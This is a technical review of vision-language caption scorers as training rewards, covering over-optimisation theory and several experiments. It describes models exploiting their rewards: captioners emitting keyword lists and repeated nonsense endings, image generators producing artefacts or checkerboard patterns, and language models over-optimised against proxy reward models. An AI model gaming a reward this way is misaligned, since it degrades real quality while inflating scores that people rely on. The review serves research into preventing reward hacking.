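Question-based scorers split the one big question into many small ones. TIFA, designed to check whether an image generator had followed its prompt, uses a language model to turn the text into questions such as "Is there a dog?" and "What colour is the sofa?" A vision-language model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of answers that agree with the text. The individual answers show which part of a caption is wrong. In *REVEALER*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) object that such methods rely on question templates, which can miss parts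 of a complicated text.

REVEALER, an alternative from Shi and colleagues, splits the text into elements such as objects, attributes and activities. For each element, the model produces boxes that mark where the element is in the image, a written explanation of whether it matches, and a score from 0 to 1. Shi and colleagues first trained a vision-language model on 5,000 worked examples. They then trained it on 20,000 harder examples with GRPO, which compares rollouts within a group, and rewarded the right format, accurate boxes and accurate scores. The reward for accurate scores is 1 minus the average squared difference between the model's scores and the correct ones, so large errors reduce it disproportionately more than small ones.

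REVEALER, which has 8 billion parameters, judges 85.3% of elements correctly on EvalMuse-40K, a collection of generated images with human labels for each element. TIFA with Gemini 3 Pro gets 81.3% and VQAScore 65.5%. REVEALER has an advantage here because it was trained on another part of the same collection. On GenAI-Bench, which it was not trained on, its lead over VQAScore is much smaller (86.8% against 84.1%).

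Training the scorer took only about 136 hours of GPU time, but using it takes a lot of compute because it writes an explanation for every element. A caption with 20 elements needs 20 judgements, and a group of eight such captions needs 160. At 85% accuracy, about three of the 20 would be wrong. Drawing boxes can also reduce accuracy if they are in the wrong place. In a check on 2,000 image-text pairs with hand-drawn boxes, the model was 89.6% accurate when it marked the right place, 81.2% when it marked nothing and judged the image as a whole, and 76.3% when it marked the wrong place. When it marked the wrong place, 46.2% of its explanations contained hallucinations. All of these tests use pictures made from a prompt, and a captioning model looking at photographs may make different mistakes.

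### How a scorer can pass one kind of test and fail the other

VQAScore is much better than CLIPScore on minimal pairs but agrees less with the experts on Flickr8K-Expert (41.0 against 52.3), so a scorer can do better on one kind of test and worse on the other. Gomes and colleagues found a similar difference between tests within one scorer. They trained BEiTScore with and without its first stage, in which it learns to tell true captions from altered ones. This training barely affects agreement with human ratings of ordinary captions, as both versions of the large model have a tau of 59.5 on Composite. It makes a large difference on the other tests. The full version gets 34.5% on Winoground, against 27.0% without the first stage, and its AUC on nocaps-FOIL is 88.8%, against 75.5%.

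The reason is that the captions people rated in Flickr8K-Expert include some that have nothing to do with the image, and a scorer gets a lot of credit for ranking those last. As an invented example, suppose that unrelated captions score 0.40 on average and matching ones 0.75, and that wording and other irrelevant features shift each score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.042. The gap of 0.35 is more than eight times that, so the scorer almost never ranks an unrelated caption above a matching one. But if swapping "dog" and "sofa" lowers the score by only 0.01, the true caption will score higher only about 59% of the time. The same scorer with the same noise would look excellent on one test and poor on the other.

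Training resembles the second case. When a policy writes several captions for a photograph of a dog and a sofa, nearly all of them will mention both, but they will differ on whether the dog is asleep, how many cushions there are and where the laptop is. GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same image, so the policy learns from these small differences and not from the large ones that CLIPScore measures well. Preference pairs have the same problem if both captions come from the same model. The closest comparison with human ratings is the Pascal-50S category that pairs two machine captions of one image, where CLIPScore agreed with people 70.4% of the time.

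However, rollouts differ from one another more than minimal pairs do. They aren't chosen to be difficult, and they often differ in several places, including the objects they mention. The results on FOIL suggest that CLIPScore will usually rank two captions correctly when only one of them mentions a cat. A CLIP-based reward is therefore likely to reduce invented objects more than wrong counts, positions or relations, and to do nothing about errors after the 77th token.

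## Theory and measurements of optimising an imperfect score

A scorer that usually ranks captions correctly can still be a poor training reward. Training favours the highest-scoring captions, and many of these score highly partly because the scorer overrates them. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The harm depends on how large the scorer's errors are, how often extreme errors occur, and whether errors are more common on bad captions than on good ones.

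### Why the winning caption is usually overrated

Suppose a caption's score is S = V + X, where V is its true quality and X is the scorer's error. V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A policy writes 16 captions for one image and researchers keep the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-n selection.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 above average. Half of this is error, because quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores. The winner's true quality is therefore about 1.25 above average, whereas choosing with a perfect scorer would give about 1.77.

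The general formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove for normal errors, is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

when both averages are zero. If the error's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the winner would score about 3.95, but its true quality would be only 0.79. The worse scorer reports the bigger improvement.

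A policy's captions for one image tend to be similar in quality, so scoring error probably accounts for more of the highest-scoring caption's lead than you would expect from the scorer's agreement with human ratings.

Selection is wasteful in this example, but it never lowers true quality. Going from 4 samples to 16 raises the winner's true quality from 0.73 to 1.25, and further samples keep raising it. True quality can fall only if the errors behave differently.

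### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured such a fall. Human judgements are expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score. All the models were text-only and from the GPT-3 family, and the gold scores came from a model rather than people, so the results are not direct evidence about captions or human judgements.

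Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The average gold score, relative to the starting policy, followed two formulas:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d) \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)$$

The first is for best-of-n selection and the second for reinforcement learning. In both, α sets how much true reward the policy gains as it starts to move, and β sets how quickly further movement reduces that gain. These β values are unrelated to the penalty constant β in the training objective. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) for n = 16.

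The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. With the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, it looks like this:

| d | Divergence (nats) | Samples n | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

With best-of-n, true reward peaks at about 147 samples. By 22,000 samples, it has fallen back to its level at six samples, although the score being optimised has kept rising. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, a divergence of 7.4 nats, and the gain has disappeared by about 55 nats. Because the constants are invented, comparing the two peaks doesn't show which method is better. In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to over-optimise.

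Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

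One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the small reward model and 0.48 with the gold model. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored 0.90 with the small model but −0.34 with the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold model score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for single questions don't follow the average curve neatly, and the gold model's scores are debatable too.

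Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to the reward model scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length helps.

A recent follow-up asks how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

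$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence allowed. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the data cannot support any further gain, and more movement risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much data raises log M by only 2.3. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. However, it leaves out a constant that depends on how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to others. It also doesn't give a limit for CLIPScore, because CLIP learned from image-text pairs and not from comparisons of captions.

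### What a penalty for drifting can do

The best solution to the penalised objective gives each caption a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{R/\beta}$. DPO also relies on this solution.

Suppose a list of keywords gets a CLIPScore 0.10 higher than an ordinary caption but is $e^{50}$ times less probable under the starting model. With a penalty weight of β = 0.01, the reward multiplies the list's odds relative to the caption by $e^{10}$, which is far too little to make the list common. With β = 0.001, it multiplies them by $e^{100}$, and the list becomes more probable than the caption. The two are equally probable at β = 0.002. The penalty can therefore keep out strange text only if it is large enough relative to the differences in reward.

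The penalty depends on how unusual a caption is for the starting model, not on whether the caption is true. If that model already tends to mention a keyboard next to every laptop, the penalty does not discourage this.

Experiments have given different results on whether a penalty is better than simply stopping early. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained image generators and found that a suitable penalty let the model reach the same high reward as without one while keeping its image quality, though training took longer. When they trained on a human-preference score without the penalty, the images kept their quality but lost their variety.

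*GARDO* (2025) reports that Flow-GRPO reduced image quality when it rewarded legible text, and that an ordinary penalty often slows learning and discourages exploration. *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues, 2024) includes a penalty to stop the captioning model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring outputs.

### When extreme errors are too common

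Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a divergence penalty can fail completely if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Normally distributed errors don't meet this condition, but a distribution in which the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, for x above 1, does. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. If the policy learns to produce them 1% of the time, its average reward rises by about 15, while its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.15 nats. If it instead learns to produce errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the average rises by the same amount with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With normally distributed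 rewards of standard deviation 1, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

The policy can thus write ordinary captions nearly all the time, get an enormous average reward from rare absurd ones, and stay very close to the starting model, while its true quality need not improve at all. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They also prove that weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit.

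They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models for text. Most score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have required 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

Most caption rewards are safe from the extreme version of this problem because they have a ceiling. CLIPScore cannot exceed 2.5, so if a typical caption scores 0.75, an exploit used 1% of the time adds less than 0.02 to the average. A reward equal to the share of true claims cannot exceed 1, but a reward that counts claims has no ceiling unless one is added. GRPO also limits the effect of an outlier, since one caption in a group of eight can get an advantage of at most √7, or about 2.65, however high its score.

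Light tails alone do not prevent over-optimisation, though. Kwa and colleagues suggest that true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because errors depended on quality. They give an example in which the scorer is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones. Suppose true quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error has standard deviation 2 when quality is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Outputs that score above 1 then average about 0.74 in quality. Those that score above 3 average only 0.34, because nearly all are middling outputs with large positive errors.

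Other theoretical work gives the tails a larger role. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and prove that the tail of the error determines which form occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and find that dependence does not change the type of effect if both the goal and the error are light-tailed. This seems to conflict with the example above, unless the two analyses restrict the dependence or define the effect differently. Light tails are therefore weak reassurance for a caption reward, whose errors very likely depend on quality.

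### Reward hacking in text-to-image training

A January 2026 experiment shows what such errors look like in pictures. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied the reverse of captioning, making images from text. They trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

- HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to predict which images people prefer
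- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the objects named in the prompt
- ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Each reward mostly improved the measures closest to it. HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and its metrics began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Grounding DINO and ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores. Combining HPS and Grounding DINO helped only partly. Under all four rewards, the images contained structural artefacts such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

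Hong and colleagues then checked whether the scorers could detect these faults. They made 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one faulty image for the same prompt, and counted a tie as half right. HPS scored 53%, barely above chance. Grounding DINO scored 58% and ORM 56%, and each gave both images the same score in more than 70% of the pairs. With GRPO, a tie neither encourages nor discourages the fault, so the fault can become more common if it occurs alongside something the scorer does reward.

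Their remedy, ArtifactReward, adds a reward based on the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts. They used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question, without retraining that model. ArtifactReward scored 80% on the pairs, though it had an advantage because they designed it for this distinction. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of the smaller Janus-Pro model on a separate benchmark, WISE. Before training, the Janus-Pro model scored 0.36 for realism and 0.38 for aesthetics.

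| Reward | Realism alone | With ArtifactReward | Aesthetics alone | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case but somewhat reduced aesthetic quality where HPS was involved. Even without ArtifactReward, every trained model beat the untrained one on both measures, so by this judge the flawed rewards helped overall. The harm was clearer in the larger Janus-Pro model, where training on HPS alone raised the aesthetic score from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and consistency with the prompt from 0.43 to 0.42.

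A captioner can change only the text, not the image, so its equivalent of a bent tennis racket would be a fault in the wording, the length or the choice of what to mention.

### Three predictions for captions

**Rewarding only precision favours captions with few claims.** For the photograph of the dog on the sofa, the policy's claims about the dog, the sofa, the laptop and the window might be correct with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, a caption that mentions only the dog has an expected reward of 0.99. Adding the sofa lowers it to 0.97, the laptop to 0.93 and the window to 0.87. A claim lowers the expected reward whenever it is less likely to be true than the average of the others, so the caption with the highest expected reward is "A dog". *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains captioners on checked claims, calls this failure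 "conservative under-captioning".

**Rewarding only coverage favours long captions.** If the reward is the share of the image's contents that the caption mentions, adding a claim can never lower it. Even mentioning a cat that has a 5% chance of being in the picture raises the expected reward, so the policy should keep adding guesses until it reaches the length limit. A reward based on a text-only reader may encourage overlong captions for the same reason.

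If a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses c points, making a claim with probability p of being true raises the expected score when p is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3, so a larger c makes the captions more cautious.

**Rewarding similarity favours word lists.** Because CLIP is largely insensitive to how words fit together, "Brown dog sleeping blue sofa laptop window" may score as well as a grammatical sentence, or better, since it uses no words on grammar. Adding words should eventually stop raising the score, because CLIP compares the directions of vectors and words for minor details can pull the text's vector away from the image's. *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which uses CLIP similarity as a reward, warns that incoherent text might score highly and adds a second reward for text that a language model finds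 likely.

Captioning models have exploited cruder scores in a similar way. CIDEr compares a caption with human-written ones and penalizes short captions, so some models trained on it padded their captions with common words. *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (2021) gives the example "a little girl holding a cat in a of a".

A drift penalty should work better against word lists than against short captions, because a word list is very improbable under the starting model, while a caption that stops early may not be. If the starting model ends its description after one sentence 5% of the time, always doing so adds only log 20, or about 3 nats, of drift. Preventing short captions therefore requires a reward that increases with coverage.

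### How soon the harm begins

Theory predicts the direction of these failures but not when they start for a given scorer. In Gao and colleagues' formulas, the peak depends on α and β, which researchers can estimate only by optimising against the scorer and measuring true quality separately. These constants also change with the scorer's size and training data, and divergence isn't comparable between training methods. The peak from a text experiment therefore doesn't provide a safe limit for a captioner trained on CLIPScore.

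The reward can keep rising after faithfulness and coverage start to get worse, so researchers can't use it to find where the decline begins. They have to run separate tests of faithfulness and coverage at several points during training.

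## Captioning models trained directly on image-text similarity

When researchers first rewarded a captioning model with CLIPScore alone, its captions identified their images much better but barely read as English. Later work fixed the language in several ways, but most of it still judged captions by how well they identify the right image, which doesn't require every statement in them to be true.

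### Replacing human captions with CLIPScore

Captioning models usually learn to imitate human-written captions. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues object that human captions in public datasets tend to mention only the most prominent objects, so the models leave out the details that distinguish one image from another. They used CLIPScore as the reward instead. Their captioner was a small network that first learned to imitate COCO captions for 15 passes through the data, then trained on a reward for another 25 passes, using REINFORCE with a self-critical baseline.

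Their two most relevant measures here are CIDEr and first-rank retrieval. CIDEr counts the words and short phrases that a caption shares with human captions of the same image, giving more weight to phrases that are rare across the collection. CIDEr scores can exceed 100. First-rank retrieval is the percentage of captions for which a CLIP model ranks the caption's own image as the most similar of all the test images. COCO's usual test set has 5,000 images, so random ranking would score 0.02%.

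| Reward | CIDEr | CLIPScore | First-rank retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9 |
| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5 |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4 |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8 |

With CLIPScore as the only reward, the retrieval score nearly doubled, passing the 29.5% that human captions reached (using the first of the five captions for each image). But CIDEr fell by about 90%.

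CIDEr can fall because a model correctly mentions something that none of the human captions include, such as a blue sign, but most of this drop seems to come from broken language. The caption for a view of an airport ended with "terminal window motion position area motionn". Captions for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a man cycling past a train both ended with "motion stance ear stance". An ending shared by such different pictures is unlikely to describe either of them. The policy had probably found words that raise CLIPScore for many images, which is a form of the word-list problem that theory predicts.

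Adding CIDEr to the reward prevented the collapse, but it also removed most of the benefit, since retrieval rose only to 24.4%.

### The grammar reward

Because CLIP is largely insensitive to grammar, Cho and colleagues trained the scorer to detect grammatical errors. They made damaged copies of COCO captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. They then added a small network, the grammar head, which takes CLIP's text vector and returns a probability g(c) that caption c is grammatical. The grammar head and CLIP's text encoder trained together on this task and on CLIP's original matching task, while the image encoder stayed fixed. The new reward was

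$$R(I, c) = 2 \times \text{CLIPScore}(I, c) + g(c)$$

The relative sizes of the two terms suggest why this works. Training on CLIPScore alone had raised the score by about 0.10, which adds 0.20 to the reward in this formula. A caption whose grammar score falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 loses almost a whole point, so nonsense endings no longer increase the reward if the grammar head detects them.

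CIDEr recovered to 71.0, and retrieval stayed above the human captions at 35.8%. The airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal". Some odd wording remained, such as a single zebra "standing together in the snowy ground". The method still depends partly on human captions, because the captioner and the grammar head both learned from them.

Cho and colleagues built another test, FineCapEval, in which five people described the background, objects and relations in each of 1,000 images. The score is the average share of their words that appear in the model's caption. The grammar version reached 21.8% for background and 27.5% for relations, compared with 11.6% and 19.8% after ordinary training. This is evidence that its captions cover more of the image, but false statements don't lower the score.

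Crowd workers also compared captions from the grammar version with captions from two other models. For each criterion, 10 annotators judged captions for 50 images, giving 500 judgements.

| Criterion | Preferred over ordinary training: win / lose (%) | Preferred over CIDEr reward: win / lose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 49.0 / 41.8 | 51.0 / 30.8 |
| Background | 52.8 / 35.0 | 53.9 / 25.4 |
| Objects | 52.0 / 36.6 | 55.2 / 32.8 |
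| Attributes | 57.2 / 36.8 | 55.8 / 37.2 |
| Relations | 44.6 / 44.2 | 49.2 / 39.6 |

The remaining judgements were ties. Cho and colleagues call the preference strong on all criteria, which overstates the result against ordinary training. That comparison produced 245 wins and 209 losses overall, a gap that chance could produce fairly easily even if all 500 judgements were independent. They weren't independent, because ten people judged the same 50 images. For relations, the two models were practically equal. The advantage over the CIDEr-trained model is clearer. The comparison did not include the model trained on CLIPScore alone.

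### Testing distinctiveness with people

The retrieval results are partly circular because CLIP both supplied the reward and ranked the images. But words that raise a caption's similarity to every image equally don't change the ranking, so nonsense endings of that kind would not improve retrieval. The captions probably did contain more information about their own images, but a CLIP-based test doesn't measure whether people could use it.

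Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, tested this with people. Their method, DiscriTune, makes retrieval itself the reward. The captioner describes a target image, and a frozen CLIP model uses the caption to find the target among 100 images, 99 of them random distractors. If m(c, i) is the match between caption c and image i, and D is the set of distractors, the reward is

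$$R(c, i, D) = \log \frac{e^{m(c,i)}}{\sum_{i' \in D \cup \{i\}} e^{m(c,i')}}$$

The reward is the log of the probability of choosing the target image. If a phrase adds the same amount to the caption's match score for every image, that amount cancels out in the probability and the reward doesn't change. CLIPScore depends only on the target image, so the same phrase can still raise it.

Dessì and colleagues created DiscriTune by fine-tuning ClipCap, which combines CLIP's image encoder with the language model GPT-2, on images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web pictures with their alt texts. Crowd workers then used captions to pick each target image from a set of ten similar-looking images. They chose correctly 47.6% of the time with DiscriTune's captions, 42.8% with human captions and 36.2% with the original ClipCap captions, compared with 10% by chance.

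The improvement over ClipCap is good evidence that training on a CLIP-based reward can make captions more useful to people. The advantage over human captions is less certain. If each of the 500 sets of images had one answer per caption type, the standard error of the 4.8-point gap would be about 3 points. The human captions were also a weak baseline, because they were alt text, which often makes little sense away from its web page. One read "digital art selected for the #", while DiscriTune described a boy in a pond with many stars.

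DiscriTune's language did not collapse either. The model's CIDEr score fell from 87.2 to 55.3 on Conceptual Captions but rose from 37.0 to 53.2 on COCO. The training had moved the model away from the style of alt text and towards plain description.

The comparison with distractors may not be the main reason for the success. In a preliminary test on another dataset, a plain cosine reward, equivalent to CLIPScore, gave 85.2% retrieval, compared with 86.2% for the discriminative reward. Dessì and colleagues attribute the fluent language to starting from a fluent model, but Cho and colleagues also started from a model with ordinary caption training. Part of the explanation may be that Dessì and colleagues used a very small learning rate (10⁻⁷) and only two passes through Conceptual Captions, which probably kept the policy close to its starting point.

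Making the distractors harder did not clearly help. When the distractors included ten close neighbours during training, retrieval on COCO rose from 84.8% to 85.2%, but CIDEr fell from 105.4 to 98.7. On Conceptual Captions, retrieval fell slightly. Dessì and colleagues suspect that the harder task makes the captioner fit the quirks of the CLIP model that does the retrieval.

### Two other ways to keep the language fluent

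ESPER, the system in *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning*, keeps GPT-2 frozen to preserve the quality of its language. CLIP is also frozen, and training changes only a small network that turns an image's CLIP vector into ten vectors for GPT-2. The main reward is the cosine similarity between image and text. To discourage incoherent text, ESPER also penalizes repetition and drift from text-only GPT-2, and rewards text that has a high probability under a language model without the image.

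ESPER, trained on COCO images without their matching captions, reached a CIDEr of 29.1. When GPT-2 first learned the style of COCO captions from text alone, CIDEr rose to 78.2, above the 63.6 of the best earlier method in the comparison. Style can therefore shift CIDEr by almost 50 points, which is another reason not to treat a lower CIDEr as a measure of caption errors.

The likelihood reward might encourage hallucinations that come from associations in language, such as a fork beside a plate of food, although the CLIP reward discourages them. CIDEr can't be used to tell whether such hallucinations increase, because it is computed without the image.

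In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) reproduced the collapse and then used its results to improve the scorer. With a CLIP ViT-B/32 image encoder, CLIPScore training reduced CIDEr from 112.4 to 1.1 and raised the average number of repeated words per caption from about 1.5 to 11.2. They report that the model appeared to start exploiting the score within a few steps. Training with PAC-S, a version of CLIPScore that agrees better with human ratings, did less damage but still lowered CIDEr to 40.7, which shows that a scorer can agree better with people and still be unsafe to optimise.

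Their method, Self-Cap, works in three steps:

1. Train captioners on CLIPScore and PAC-S, and collect their faulty captions.
2. Fine-tune CLIP on COCO images with their correct captions, using the faulty captions as extra mismatches.
3. Train the captioner again, with the new scorer as the reward.

Self-Cap raised CIDEr to 81.4 and cut repeated words to 2.6 per caption. First-rank retrieval reached 47.1%, compared with 24.8% after ordinary training, though CLIP again did the ranking.

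The choice of faulty captions made a large difference. CIDEr was 81.4 when Moratelli and colleagues used errors that captioners had produced, 41.2 when they damaged human captions with hand-written rules, and 60.4 when they combined the two. A scorer apparently needs examples of the faults that optimisation causes. However, with the same ResNet-50 image encoder, Self-Cap's CIDEr was only one point above that of Cho and colleagues' grammar reward (72.0 against 71.0), and Self-Cap's captions repeated words slightly more often. Its scorer learned from one round of failures, so longer training could still uncover new ones.

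### Distinctive captions can be false

If the photograph of the dog on the sofa competes with 99 random photographs, the caption "A brown dog sleeps on a blue sofa next to a cat" will probably still identify it, even though it shows no cat, because few other pictures contain a brown dog and a blue sofa. The true caption "A dog" will fail if another picture shows a dog more clearly. A reward for distinctiveness can therefore favour a false, detailed caption over a true, vague one.

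Dessì and colleagues found such a case in their experiment with people. DiscriTune wrongly called a cartoon avatar a bird, but it also mentioned a pink nose, which was enough for the participant to choose the right image. Cho and colleagues' examples include another possible error. Two of the human captions for a photograph of a dog beside a plate mention broccoli, while the model trained on CLIPScore alone mentions macaroni and pasta. The plate might have held all three, but the CIDEr and retrieval scores don't measure whether it did.

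Checking attributes is also important for DiscriTune because of the words it favours. Nine of the ten adjectives most typical of its captions were "colorful" or names of colours and fabrics, such as "red", "green" and "denim". Colours help to distinguish images, but CLIP-type encoders often fail to detect when a caption swaps them between objects.

The experiments by Cho and colleagues and Dessì and colleagues show that training on image-text similarity can make captioners' descriptions more specific, and DiscriTune's test shows that people can use those descriptions. Neither group reported a hallucination rate, so the experiments don't show whether this training raises or lowers the share of false statements.

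### Hallucination after adapting to each image

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured hallucination in *Mitigating Image Captioning Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*. They adapt a model separately to each test image. The model writes five candidate captions, a scorer rates them, and a policy-gradient update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. After five rounds, the model writes its final caption and is reset to its original parameters. The updates change only the scaling numbers in the language model's normalisation layers, which are less than 0.004% of all parameters.

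The reward adds two scores. The alignment score is the CLIP cosine similarity between image and caption. The non-hallucination score comes from a small classifier on top of frozen CLIP encoders. This classifier was trained on image-caption pairs and false captions written by the language model Llama 3. On test pairs, its F1 was 86.5% for wrong objects, 80.7% for wrong attributes and 75.5% for wrong relations.

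Zhao and colleagues tested two models on AMBER, each with a 7-billion-parameter language model. In the table, CHAIR is the hallucination rate per object, Hal is the rate per response, and Cover measures coverage.

| Model | Reward | CHAIR (%) | Cover (%) | Hal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | None | 8.8 | 52.2 | 38.2 |
| InstructBLIP | Alignment only | 7.0 | 54.5 | 33.2 |
| InstructBLIP | Both scores | 6.5 | 54.1 | 31.6 |
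| LLaVA | None | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 |
| LLaVA | Alignment only | 7.3 | 50.1 | 31.6 |
| LLaVA | Both scores | 6.7 | 49.9 | 30.8 |

The alignment score alone accounts for 5.0 points of the 6.6-point fall in Hal for InstructBLIP and 4.8 points of the 5.6-point fall for LLaVA. InstructBLIP's captions also mentioned more of the annotated objects, so leaving objects out does not explain its improvement. LLaVA's coverage fell by about one point, and the alignment score accounted for less than half of its improvement in CHAIR. The fall in Hal fits the results of the FOIL tests, in which CLIPScore was good at detecting wrong objects.

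These results cover only objects, even though the classifier was also trained on attributes and relations. The policy is reset after five updates, which leaves little time for the behaviours seen in longer training to develop, and the updates have to be repeated for every image. Zhao and colleagues also claim a 68.3% improvement over an earlier method, visual contrastive decoding. That comparison is hard to trust because LLaVA hallucinated in 97.5% of responses with the earlier method, compared with 36.4% on its own. A fault in the set-up seems more likely than the earlier method making LLaVA that much worse.

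### A frozen encoder as a reward for making images

*LVRPO* (Mo and Yun, 2026) uses a similarity reward to train BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images. The training uses GRPO with groups of eight outputs. A frozen SigLIP 2 encoder supplies the main reward, and two smaller rewards measure whether the output follows explicit instructions and agrees with known facts.

The formula for LVRPO's similarity reward compares a generated image with its prompt, so the paper is mainly evidence about making images from text, not about writing faithful captions. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, counts, colours and positions, the score rose from 0.82 to 0.91. Scores on image understanding also rose, for example from 69.3 to 72.1 on MMVP, a test of visual perception. But Mo and Yun did not use a hallucination benchmark, and MathVista, one of the tests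 on which they report a gain, also appears in their list of training sources.

They also tried training the encoder along with the policy. Within about 1,500 steps, the encoder had drifted and the policy had learned to produce checkerboard patterns that scored higher than natural images. Keeping the encoder frozen prevented this. However, a policy can still exploit a frozen scorer, as Cho and colleagues' captioner did with a CLIP model that stayed fixed during caption training.

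### Does the risk of hacking remain?

*Re3Cap* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that CLIP-based rewards remain highly vulnerable to reward hacking because the scorers are poor at judging how the parts of a caption fit together. The paper cites earlier work for this weakness, which is well supported, but a policy may not exploit it in a given training run.

One of their experiments gives related evidence. They sampled many captions per image and kept the one with the best BLEU-4 score, another measure of overlap with human captions. One model was trained with a reward that compared the original image with the images its caption retrieved. It did well with one sample but fell below the untrained model with more, apparently because training had made its captions less varied. This loss of variety is a drawback, but it isn't reward hacking, and the reward was not CLIPScore.

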